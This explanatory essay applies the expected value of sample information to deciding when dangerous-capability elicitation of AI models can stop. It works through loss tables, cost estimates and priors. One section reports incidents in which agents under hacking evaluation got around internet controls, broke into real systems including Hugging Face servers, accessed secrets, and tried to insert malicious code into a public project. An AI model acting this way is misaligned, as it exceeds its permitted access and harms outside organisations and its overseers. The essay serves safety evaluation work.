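# Expected value of sample information as a stopping rule for AI capability elicitation

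## The rule and the ideas it rests on

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures how much a test would, on average, lower the expected loss from a decision not yet made. It comes from Bayesian decision theory, the branch of statistics that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and uses them to choose between actions. EVSI gives a stopping rule when it is compared with the cost of a test, including the time it takes. Under this rule, testing continues only while the next test is worth more than it costs. Health economists already use this comparison to judge whether a proposed study is worth running, and people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities could use it to decide when they have tested enough.

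### Capability elicitation and the null result

Capability elicitation means using prompts, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and larger compute budgets to find out the most a model can do. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it work in steps and act on what it gets back, and fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for risks such as help with cyberattacks, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty.

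In safety work, evaluators look for a hazard, meaning a dangerous capability that the model has but testing has not yet shown. They work in rounds, each a package of elicitation work specified in advance, and decide after each one whether to continue. A round that ends without showing the hazard gives a null result. Either the model lacks the capability, or the round was not good enough to bring it out.

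The second explanation is plausible. In March 2026 AISI and the security firm Irregular published a test of how much hacking scores depend on the budget, in which models could spend up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. It found that a fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models do more with the extra tokens. The study deliberately used simple techniques, so its best scores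 are still a lower bound.

Test settings other than budget also matter. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviews work on the "elicitation gap", the finding that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. On their account, a capability claim that doesn't specify how the model was elicited is a claim about only one test configuration.

More effort does not always turn up more capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning. But a plateau is ambiguous, because timeouts and caps on the number of turns can also produce one, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a hazard but never proves its absence. How much the probability falls depends on how likely the round was to find the hazard if it was there.

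This leaves elicitation without a natural end, since there is always another prompt to try. In the AISI tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so equal gains in performance required exponentially more tokens. A single run cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and many repeats. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) puts the cost of a single task in some agentic benchmarks at hundreds of dollars, and adds that slow evaluation leaves less time to fix whatever it finds.

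A promise to elicit capabilities thoroughly does not specify how much elicitation is enough. One developer's safety framework commits it to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to avoid underestimating its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework half marks on this point because the developer offered no empirical reason to think the effort was comprehensive and did not tie that effort to what an attacker might achieve. Without such a reason, the deadline or the budget determines when elicitation stops.

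### A decision about an umbrella

A classic example used in *The Value of Information in War* illustrates the theory behind the rule. A person with a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain and must decide whether to buy an umbrella. Suppose the umbrella costs $20.

There are two states of the world, rain and no rain, and the person controls neither. There are two acts, buying and going without. Each pairing of an act with a state has a loss: $20 for buying, whatever the weather; $500 for going without in the rain; nothing for going without on a dry day. The 10% is the prior, the probability of a state before some new piece of evidence. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $20 for buying and 0.1 × $500 = $50 for going without. A Bayesian picks the act with the lower expected loss, so the default act, the one to take if no more information arrives, is to buy.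 (The two acts would tie at a 4% chance of rain, the break-even probability.)

Now suppose a forecast is for sale. When rain is coming, it predicts rain 80% of the time; that is its hit rate. When the day will be dry, it wrongly predicts rain 10% of the time; that is its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior to give the posterior, the probability of a state after the evidence. For a forecast of dry weather:

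P(rain | "dry") = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

At a 2.4% chance of rain, the expected loss from going without an umbrella is about $12. This is less than the $20 price, so the person doesn't buy one. A forecast of rain raises the probability to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%, and the person buys. A "dry" forecast corresponds to a null result in elicitation. It makes rain less likely without ruling it out, and here it lowers the probability enough to change the decision.

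### What information is worth

An infallible forecast sets the upper limit. With one in hand, the person would buy only on the 10% of days when it rains, for an expected loss of 0.1 × $20 = $2 instead of $20. The difference, $18, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most that any testing could be worth. Write ℓ(a, s) for the loss from act a in state s, and E for an average over whatever is still unknown. Then:

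EVPI = minₐ E[ℓ(a, s)] − E[minₐ ℓ(a, s)]

The left-hand term is the expected loss of the best act chosen now. The right-hand term is the expected loss when the decision-maker learns the state before choosing, so it takes the minimum loss in each state and then averages over states.

Real tests err, and for them the relevant quantity is EVSI, the expected fall in loss from acting after a given test instead of before it. The formula has the same shape, except that the decision-maker learns a result x and not the state itself:

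EVSI = minₐ E[ℓ(a, s)] − Eₓ[minₐ E[ℓ(a, s) | x]]

The fallible forecast is "rain" 17% of the time, and the person then loses $20. It is "dry" the other 83% of the time, and the expected loss is then about $12.05. Weighted by these probabilities, the average loss is $13.40, so the EVSI is $20 − $13.40 = $6.60, well below the $18 ceiling.

Subtracting the price of the test gives the expected net gain of sampling:

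Expected net gain = EVSI − cost of the test

The forecast is worth buying at $5, for a net gain of $1.60, but not at $7. At any price over $18, the person can refuse it without asking how accurate it is. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give the same test for medical and public-health studies: a study is worth doing if its EVSI exceeds its cost, and the best sample size is the one with the greatest net gain. They work in benefits to maximise and *Value of Information* works in losses to minimise, so the calculations differ only in sign.

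A test can shift beliefs and still have no value. If the forecast's hit rate is cut to 50%, a "dry" reading lowers the chance of rain from 10% to 5.8%. Going without an umbrella still carries an expected loss of $29, so the person buys one whatever the forecast, and the EVSI is zero. EVSI therefore differs from measures of information gain, such as the one *Knowing When to Stop* proposes for choosing the next observation. A round of elicitation that makes everyone's estimate more precise but could not change the release decision has an EVSI of zero.

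The person does all of these calculations before the forecast arrives. They work out the posterior and the best act for each reading the forecast might give, then average the expected payoffs of those acts, weighted by the probability of each reading. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis. With two possible results it takes a few lines of arithmetic; with many, analysts usually simulate results by computer and average over those. The posteriors must average back to the prior (here 17% of 47% plus 83% of 2.4% is 10%), which helps check the arithmetic. It also means nobody can plan a test that is bound to reassure, because if a null result would lower the probability of a hazard, a positive one must raise it.

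### Raiffa, Schlaifer and Howard

These quantities entered general use through *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School. Schlaifer was trained as a scholar of classical Greek but took over statistics teaching when the school's only statistician retired. He read the standard works on his own and decided that they were wrong to study uncertainty apart from the decisions that depended on it. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that the two set out in 1958 to prove that subjectivists could do whatever the orthodox "objectivists" could do, only better. Their 1961 book was a reference volume and sold modestly at first, but Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, credits it and a companion textbook with a tremendous impact on the Bayesian revival of the 1960s.

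The book supplied a way to calculate the value of a sample before taking it. In his teaching, Raiffa laid the problem out as a tree with four moves: the decision-maker chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the decision-maker chooses an act, and the true state is revealed. Objectivists would assign probabilities only to results given an assumed state, which in the umbrella case means the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Those two rates alone don't determine how often rain will be forecast, or how likely rain is when it is forecast. With a prior as well, the analyst can use Bayes' rule to find the probabilities for every chance move, then work back from the losses at the tips of the tree to find what the experiment is worth.

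Raiffa also changed his mind about optional stopping, the practice of looking at results as they come in and using them to decide when to quit. As a young lecturer at Columbia he had warned students about it, and in classical testing it can inflate the rate of false findings. By the time he spoke to Fienberg he no longer thought it was a danger. For a Bayesian, the posterior depends on the results seen, not on what the tester would have done if other results had come in. An evaluator may therefore check after every round and stop when another round isn't worth running, though the prior and the hit rate still have to be right.

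Ronald Howard of Stanford added a general theory of the price of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal any uncertain quantity and asked what a decision-maker should pay for this. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Learning the costs alone is worth 1/96 of a unit, and learning the rival bid alone is worth 27/96. Learning both is worth 29/96, more than the sum of the two. This is because a company that knows only the rival bid will undercut it whenever it exceeds the expected cost, so it will sometimes win work at a loss and sometimes pass up profitable work. Knowing its costs as well prevents both mistakes.

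Two pieces of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two advisers who read the same sources may each be worth consulting, but after one has spoken the other adds nothing. Rounds of elicitation can likewise be worth more or less together than separately, so an evaluator cannot find the value of a testing programme by valuing each round on its own and adding up the results.

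### Free evidence and costly evidence

A theorem explains why the rule must include the cost of testing. If a test is free, seeing its result before acting never raises a Bayesian's expected loss, and it lowers that loss whenever some possible result would make a different act better. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

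The umbrella figures contain the whole proof. Split each act's expected loss according to what the forecast reads:

| Act | Forecast reads "rain" | Forecast reads "dry" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy | $3.40 | $16.60 | $20 |
| Go without | $40 | $10 | $50 |

Someone who decides now has to take a whole row, and the smaller total is $20. Someone who waits for the forecast can take the smaller figure in each column, $3.40 and $10, which makes $13.40. Choosing column by column can never come out worse than choosing a single row, whatever the numbers in the table. In symbols, with g(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x:

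Σₓ minₐ g(a, x) ≤ minₐ Σₓ g(a, x)

The two sides are equal when one act is best after every result, as with the 50% forecast above.

The theorem is about expected loss, so individual days can still turn out badly. On 2% of days the forecast will be "dry" but it will rain and ruin the suit. The theorem also rests on assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must not disturb the thing it tests; Skyrms's counterexample is a film comedian who strikes his only match to make sure it is dry. The decision-maker must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then take the act that is best on the new probabilities. This second assumption matters in elicitation because a developer that will release its model whatever the tests show gets no value from testing it, however good the tests are.

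If evidence really were free there would be no stopping question, since one more look could not hurt. A price changes that. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* work through a case with two states and two acts, where the wrong act costs b and, without testing, has probability p. Each observation costs c. It either reveals the state outright or, with probability α, reveals nothing. A plan to take n observations then has an expected total loss of

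pbαⁿ + cn

Each observation multiplies the expected loss from a wrong act by α and adds c to the cost of observing. If pb = $50, α = ½ and c = $4, the total is $50 with no observations, $29 with one, $20.50 with two and $18.25 with three. A fourth raises it to about $19.13, so the best plan of this kind has three. If c were zero, every further observation would lower the total.

### The rule and its inputs

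For elicitation, the rule is to run another round if its EVSI exceeds its cost, and otherwise to stop and take the default act. This is the myopic form of the rule, since it evaluates only the next round. Under the non-myopic form, elicitation stops only when no plan of further rounds, however long, is worth its expected cost.

To apply it, an evaluator has to put a figure or a name to each of the following:

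- the acts open to the decision-maker, such as releasing the model without restrictions or restricting it;
- the losses from choosing wrongly, which are the release loss L if the model is hazardous and the restriction cost D if it is harmless;
- the prior p, the probability that the hazard is present, given everything seen so far;
- the hit rate d, the probability that the round shows the hazard if it is present;
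- the false-alarm rate f, the probability that the round appears to show the hazard when it is absent;
- the round cost c, everything given up to run the round, in the same units as L and D.

After each round, the posterior becomes the prior for the next, and the calculation repeats with that round's hit rate, false-alarm rate and cost. Because p, L and D are partly matters of judgement, two careful organisations can disagree about whether to continue after the same null result.

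## Stating the decision, the losses and the cost of a round

A round of elicitation can be worth its cost only if its result could change a decision. Anyone applying the rule therefore starts by writing down the available actions, the loss from each if it turned out to be wrong, and the cost of another round.

### The acts a result could change

The developer of a new model can usually choose among at least three acts: releasing the model to everyone, releasing it with safeguards such as identity checks and filters on dangerous requests, or delaying it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) further divides release into open weights, which anyone can download and modify; a public API, through which anyone can send requests to a model on the developer's machines; access for vetted customers only; and access for the company's staff only. The list needs only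 the acts that the decision-maker would seriously consider, so a company that would never publish the weights can leave that option out.

The evaluator lists each result the round might give and the action that would follow it. If every result would lead to the same action, the EVSI is zero.

The entries have to describe what the organisation would actually do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities can override accurate test results. An evaluator who expects that to happen should write "release" next to the bad result too. The act must also still be possible when the result arrives. A round that finishes after the launch can't delay it, though it might still lead the developer to withdraw the model.

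Two models from April 2026 illustrate the difference a written link between result and act makes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a published threshold for hacking ability, classed its model as above it, and brought in safeguards and a programme of vetted access. Anthropic's policy contained no such threshold, so the stronger result triggered no formal step under it, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic's testing may still have been useful, since a company can act on a result without a written threshold. But an outsider calculating the EVSI of another round would have had to guess which results would change which acts.

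### The loss table

Most of the arithmetic needs only two acts. "Release" means making the model available without restrictions on who may use it, and "restrict" covers both delay and tight limits on access. With two states of the world, hazardous and harmless, the release loss L and the restriction cost D fit into a table of four entries:

| Act | Model is hazardous | Model is harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
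| Release | L | 0 |
| Restrict | 0 | D |

Each column measures losses relative to the better act for that state, so the zero for restricting a hazardous model doesn't mean that restricting it loses nothing. Suppose releasing a hazardous model would do $1.05 billion of harm, and restricting any model, hazardous or not, gives up $50 million of benefits. Subtracting $50 million from both entries in the hazardous column leaves L = $1 billion for releasing and zero for restricting, while D = $50 million. The subtraction can't change the decision, because the difference in loss between the two acts stays the same. It can't change EVPI or EVSI either, because each is a difference between two expected losses and the subtraction lowers both by the same amount.

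With probability p that the hazard is present, the expected losses are:

Release: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

Restrict: p × 0 + (1 − p) × D = (1 − p)D

The two acts tie when pL = (1 − p)D. Collecting the terms in p gives p(D + L) = D, so the break-even probability is

p* = D / (D + L)

The default act is release below p* and restriction above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so if L is twenty times D, p* is 1/21 whether the losses are in millions or billions.

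EVPI follows from the same table. A decision-maker who knew the true state would restrict a hazardous model and release a harmless one, and would lose nothing either way. The expected loss with perfect information is therefore zero, and EVPI equals the whole expected loss of the default act:

EVPI = min(pL, (1 − p)D)

### The running example

One example will carry the calculations from here on. Its figures are invented, and none of them is an estimate of real risk. A developer is about to release a model that might have a hacking ability that testing has not yet shown. The inputs are:

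| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Release loss, L | $1 billion |
| Restriction cost, D | $50 million |
| Round cost, c | $1 million |
| Prior probability of the hazard, p | 2% |
| Hit rate, d | 0.3 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 0 |

Estimating p and d is a separate job, and for now they are simply given. The break-even probability is 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%. Here are the expected losses at the example's prior of 2%, at break-even, and at a more worrying 20%:

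| p | Release | Restrict | Default act | EVPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $20 million | $49 million | Release | $20 million |
| 4.8% | $47.6 million | $47.6 million | Either | $47.6 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $40 million | Restrict | $40 million |

At a 2% probability of the hazard, the developer would release the model if testing stopped now, and no test could be worth more than $20 million. A $25 million round would therefore cost more than it could be worth, whatever its hit rate. A $1 million round is cheap enough to consider, but that alone doesn't justify paying for twenty of them, because each would miss the hazard 70% of the time.

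EVPI is largest at the break-even probability, p*, where the two acts have the same expected loss. It falls by $10 million for each percentage point below p* and by $0.5 million for each percentage point above it. With these losses, no programme of testing could be worth more than $47.6 million, whatever the prior.

The default act also determines which result matters. When p is 2%, the default is to release the model, so a round has value because it might find the hazard and stop the release. When p is 20%, the default is to keep the model restricted, so if there are no false alarms, a round has value only if a null result could lower p enough to justify release.

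The running example assumes that the developer has no option between release and restriction. Suppose the developer could also release the model with strict safeguards that would prevent 90% of L but cost $10 million in lost use if the model were harmless. At p = 2%, the expected loss would be 0.02 × $100 million + 0.98 × $10 million = $11.8 million. This is lower than the expected loss from either release or restriction, and safeguards would remain the best option for any p between about 1.1% and 29%. EVPI would fall from $20 million to $11.8 million. An evaluator who omits a cheap safeguard will therefore overstate the maximum value of testing.

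### What goes into L

L is an expected loss, given that the hazard is present. It depends on how often people would misuse the capability, how much harm they would add, and how much of that harm the developer could still prevent after release. Anterola and colleagues start with one type of attack at a time:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They work this out with and without AI for each type of attack, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for the release condition. The factor is 1 for a public API and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into other tools.

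To get L from a yearly figure, the evaluator also needs to know how long the harm would last. Once somebody notices the misuse, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. In the running example, a hazardous model would add $4.2 billion of harm a year if unchecked. Ordinary filters would block half of it, and the developer would notice and withdraw the model after six months. That leaves $4.2 billion × ½ × ½ = $1.05 billion of harm. Subtracting the $50 million that restriction would have cost gives L = $1 billion.

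L already assumes that the hazard is present, so an overall estimate of the chance that "this model causes a disaster" can't be used directly to calculate it. That estimate includes p, so the calculation would multiply by p twice. L also has to be measured against restricting only this model while everything else carries on. If customers can already buy an equally capable model elsewhere, restricting this one prevents less harm and L is smaller.

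Published estimates for cybercrime are large and very rough. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview on a public API would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. All their dollar figures scale with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the added harm ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The central figure also assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenders could offset three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

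The paper describes its inputs as illustrative. The one conclusion it defends strongly is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year of expected harm. It uses that benchmark because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. But SB 53 concerns a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from a great many small crimes. The estimate is also awkward as a value for L, because its baseline is a world without AI attackers, not a world in which one developer holds back one model.

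*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For the model of ransomware against small firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI systems solved harder test tasks. The researchers also had a language model play five different experts, and used its answers for the other eight models. In seven of the nine models, expected losses were higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI.

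Where both the human and simulated experts gave estimates, their figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the gap came from quantities without an upper limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70% lower. So an evaluator with limited time for estimating L should probably spend it on the number of attackers and the damage they would do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

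In the running example, a tenfold error in L would change the answer. With L at $10 billion, p* drops to 0.5%, the default act at p = 2% becomes restriction, and EVPI is $49 million. With L at $100 million, p* rises to 33% and EVPI falls to $2 million, the price of two rounds. Smaller errors matter less. The default act stays the same until L passes $2.45 billion. Beyond that point, EVPI stays at $49 million however large L becomes, because the developer is already restricting the model. An evaluator can therefore often use a range for L, as long as the whole range lies on one side of the value at which the default act changes.

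Adding up losses across types of attack can also count the same harm twice. Stolen passwords may be a loss in themselves and also enable a later ransomware attack, but Anterola and colleagues add the two losses as if they were unrelated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses this with Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on other events. An analyst can use the network to get the chance of at least one successful incident in a year and its expected impact.

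The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses how to convert capability evaluations into risk assessments. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical threshold for this field and concluded that the data couldn't support one. An attacker has to complete several stages, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each. An AI model that makes planning much easier may still add little to L if the laboratory work remains very hard. But some stages can be completed in several ways, and a risk model that includes only one of them will understate the chance of completing that stage.

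For the worst outcomes, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a loss of $120 trillion from an engineered pandemic and $5.5 trillion from a conflict over Taiwan. The pandemic figure is the midpoint of the losses if 25% to 35% of the world's population died, at $50,000 per death. The Taiwan figure falls within a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Each figure is the loss if the event happens, so to get L the evaluator still has to multiply it by the chance that releasing a hazardous model would cause the event. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the pandemic would contribute $1.2 billion. The price per death is also a choice, and the pandemic total is proportional to it.

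The rule assumes that L is finite, and the evaluator must state whether L counts only the developer's losses or everyone's. In the running example, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would set L at $100 million and see little reason to test. The evaluator must also use the same scope for D and c.

### What goes into D

The restriction cost is what the world, or the developer, loses when a harmless model stays off the market, including sales, benefits to users, and competitive position. In the running example, restriction means holding the model back for fifty weeks, at a cost of $1 million a week. Only value lost for good should count. A customer who waits and buys the model a year later costs the developer much less than one who signs with a rival.

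Some benefits belong in L instead. A model that can write attacks on software can also help defenders find and patch the same flaws. Only a model with that ability can offer this help, so the benefit appears only in the hazardous column, where it reduces the net loss from release.

D gets much less attention than L. Anterola and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both estimate the harm from attacks, but neither estimates the loss from holding a model back. Yet doubling D changes the break-even probability p* exactly as much as halving L. A developer can often estimate its own lost revenue well from sales forecasts, but the benefits its users would lose are harder to price. An evaluator who counts everyone's losses in L but only the company's revenue in D will restrict too readily.

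### The price of a round

The cost of computing is the easiest part of c to estimate, and it is small for many rounds. At AISI's average of about $10 per hacking attempt, a thousand attempts cost $10,000. Irregular's longer attempts cost from under $1 each on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

Broad test suites cost more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model for a single pass. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' consistency would cost about $320,000. A single evaluation on PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, costs around $9,500, so eight would cost more than $75,000.

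Spending more on elicitation doesn't reliably reveal more capability. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. In a separate comparison, costs varied 33-fold between agent set-ups on identical tasks. The evaluator therefore needs a cost estimate for the specific round being considered, including its scaffold, and a short pilot will usually give a better estimate than a published average.

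Testing also becomes more expensive as models improve. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, found that the cost of running a test task roughly doubles when the time a human would need for it doubles. The study assumed that the length of task models can handle doubles about every seven months. If testers lengthen their tasks to keep up, and the price of computing stays the same, the cost per task will also double about every seven months. Dropping the hardest tasks saves money, but in Bova's simulations, when testers relied on a simple weighted score, it could delay or prevent the discovery that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A cheaper round may therefore have a lower hit rate, so the evaluator should change c and d together.

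Computing is only part of the bill. Bova names research time, staff budgets and testing time before release as further costs that such forecasts should include. In the running example, the $1 million breaks down like this:

| Part of the round | Invented cost |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 attempts at $10 each | $50,000 |
| Fine-tuning | $100,000 |
| Staff | $250,000 |
| Half a week's delay to the launch | $500,000 |
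| Expected damage from accidents | $100,000 |
| Total, c | $1,000,000 |

The round takes a week, but only half of that delays the launch, because the other half overlaps with other preparations. At $1 million a week, the half-week delay costs more than the computing, fine-tuning and staff combined. The $320,000 for a full set of repeats on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard equals the cost of a little over two days of delay. When launches are this valuable, spending more on computing to finish sooner may be the cheapest way to lower c.

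### Harm done by the testing itself

Eliciting dangerous capabilities can itself do damage. Testers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, and in 2026 several organisations found that models under test had attacked real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most expensive case. During hacking evaluations in July, the company's agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and could read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI. OpenAI then paused part of its training on models it meant to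 deploy, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company gave no dollar figure but wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misconfigured test environment had left a path to the internet open, so the agents didn't have to break out. The company stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first signs. A fourth incident came to light in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. The search and the stoppage are costs of testing too.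 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had no need to escape. It found no resulting real-world harm and shut the evaluation down within about an hour of the first alert.

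To include accidents in c, the evaluator can multiply the number of attempts by the chance of an accident in each and by the loss per accident. In the running example, 5,000 attempts, a 1 in 50,000 chance and a loss of $1 million add $100,000 to c. The chance is hard to estimate from past cases. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI had 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. The models and test conditions differed, and all of AISI's cases came from a single evaluation, so neither rate transfers directly to a new round.

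The chance probably rises with elicitation effort. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of its incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. A later round that pushes a model harder on tasks it has already failed may therefore cost more than an earlier one, even if the computing bill is the same.

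Much of this damage falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. If L counts everyone's losses, the accident term has to count theirs.

Precautions lower the accident term but add to other parts of c. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each test environment is isolated before an evaluation begins, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. A secure environment is built once, but the checks and monitoring recur with every round.

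### Shared costs and delay

One round can look for several hazards at once. If the decisions are separate, such as whether to switch on a filter for hacking requests and whether to switch on one for biology, the evaluator adds up the EVSIs and compares the sum with the round's total cost. A $1 million round worth $600,000 for each decision is worth running for the two together but not for either alone. The EVSIs can't be added when a single decision depends on both hazards, because either finding may be enough on its own to hold the model back. The evaluator instead calculates one EVSI for the whole round, using four states (neither hazard, hacking only, biology only, both).

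Money already spent on scaffolding doesn't count toward c, because stopping now won't bring it back. If a team built its scaffold for last year's model, c includes only the work of adapting it. The cost of a scaffold that doesn't exist yet is harder to assign. Charging the full $2 million for a new scaffold to the first round could make that round look like a waste, even though nine more rounds would use the same software. Spreading the cost over ten rounds charges $200,000 to each, but that is right only if all ten take place.

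Other people's evaluation results can also lower c. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for much the same evaluations, because few of them publish the detailed outputs. An evaluator who can get those outputs only has to pay for the tests that nobody has run.

Delay is the easiest cost to count twice, since it can enter through both c and D. In the running example, the fifty-week hold starts when the developer decides to restrict the model. Testing time comes on top of it, so the half-week belongs in c, and D stays at $50 million however many rounds come first. If the hold instead ended on a fixed date, when a new safeguard is due, half a week of testing would use up half a week of the hold, and restricting the model afterwards would cost only $49.5 million. Charging the full $50 million for restriction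 and another $500,000 for the round's delay would then count the same half-week twice. If the model was going to stay off the market until that date anyway, testing would delay nothing, and the round would cost $500,000 instead of $1 million.

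## Estimating the chance of a hazard and the chance of finding it

The running example assumes a 2% chance that the hazard is present and a 30% chance that one round would show it. An evaluator with a real model has to estimate both, and the estimates are meaningless without a precise written definition of the hazard.

### What p describes

Evaluators can assign a probability to a hazard only if they specify the capability, the level at which it becomes dangerous, who would be using the model, and that user's budget. "The model can hack" is too vague. In the running example, the hazard might be that a customer with no security training, using ordinary agent software and $10,000 of computing, can get the model to break into a typical company network in at least one attempt in ten.

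The level of the threshold matters because attackers can try more than once. Suppose a model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who makes a hundred attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one. The threshold should therefore reflect how many attempts users could make, even if the evaluator can't make that many.

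The resources include software as well as money. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) recognise that risk assessment should consider the other software a model may be built into and the computing power available to run it, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large token budgets show what well-funded users could achieve, while results at small budgets show what other users could achieve.

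The value of p also depends on the kind of access users will have. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability being tested. This definition excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning would reveal. That suits a model on the developer's own machines, but anyone can fine-tune open weights, so the same model may need a higher p for an open release.

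Evaluators will mostly have to write their own descriptions of the users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls more detailed profiles of potential attackers an underexplored opportunity. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, recommends that evaluators set their objectives before they design a protocol or run elicitation experiments. Fixing the statement of the hazard at that stage also stops anyone from redefining it after seeing the results.

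### Evidence for p

Results on easier tasks are usually the most direct evidence. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes one way to use them. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert and fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. On such a curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 50% of two-hour tasks (even odds), each doubling halves the odds. The predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is then 20% (odds of 1 to 4).

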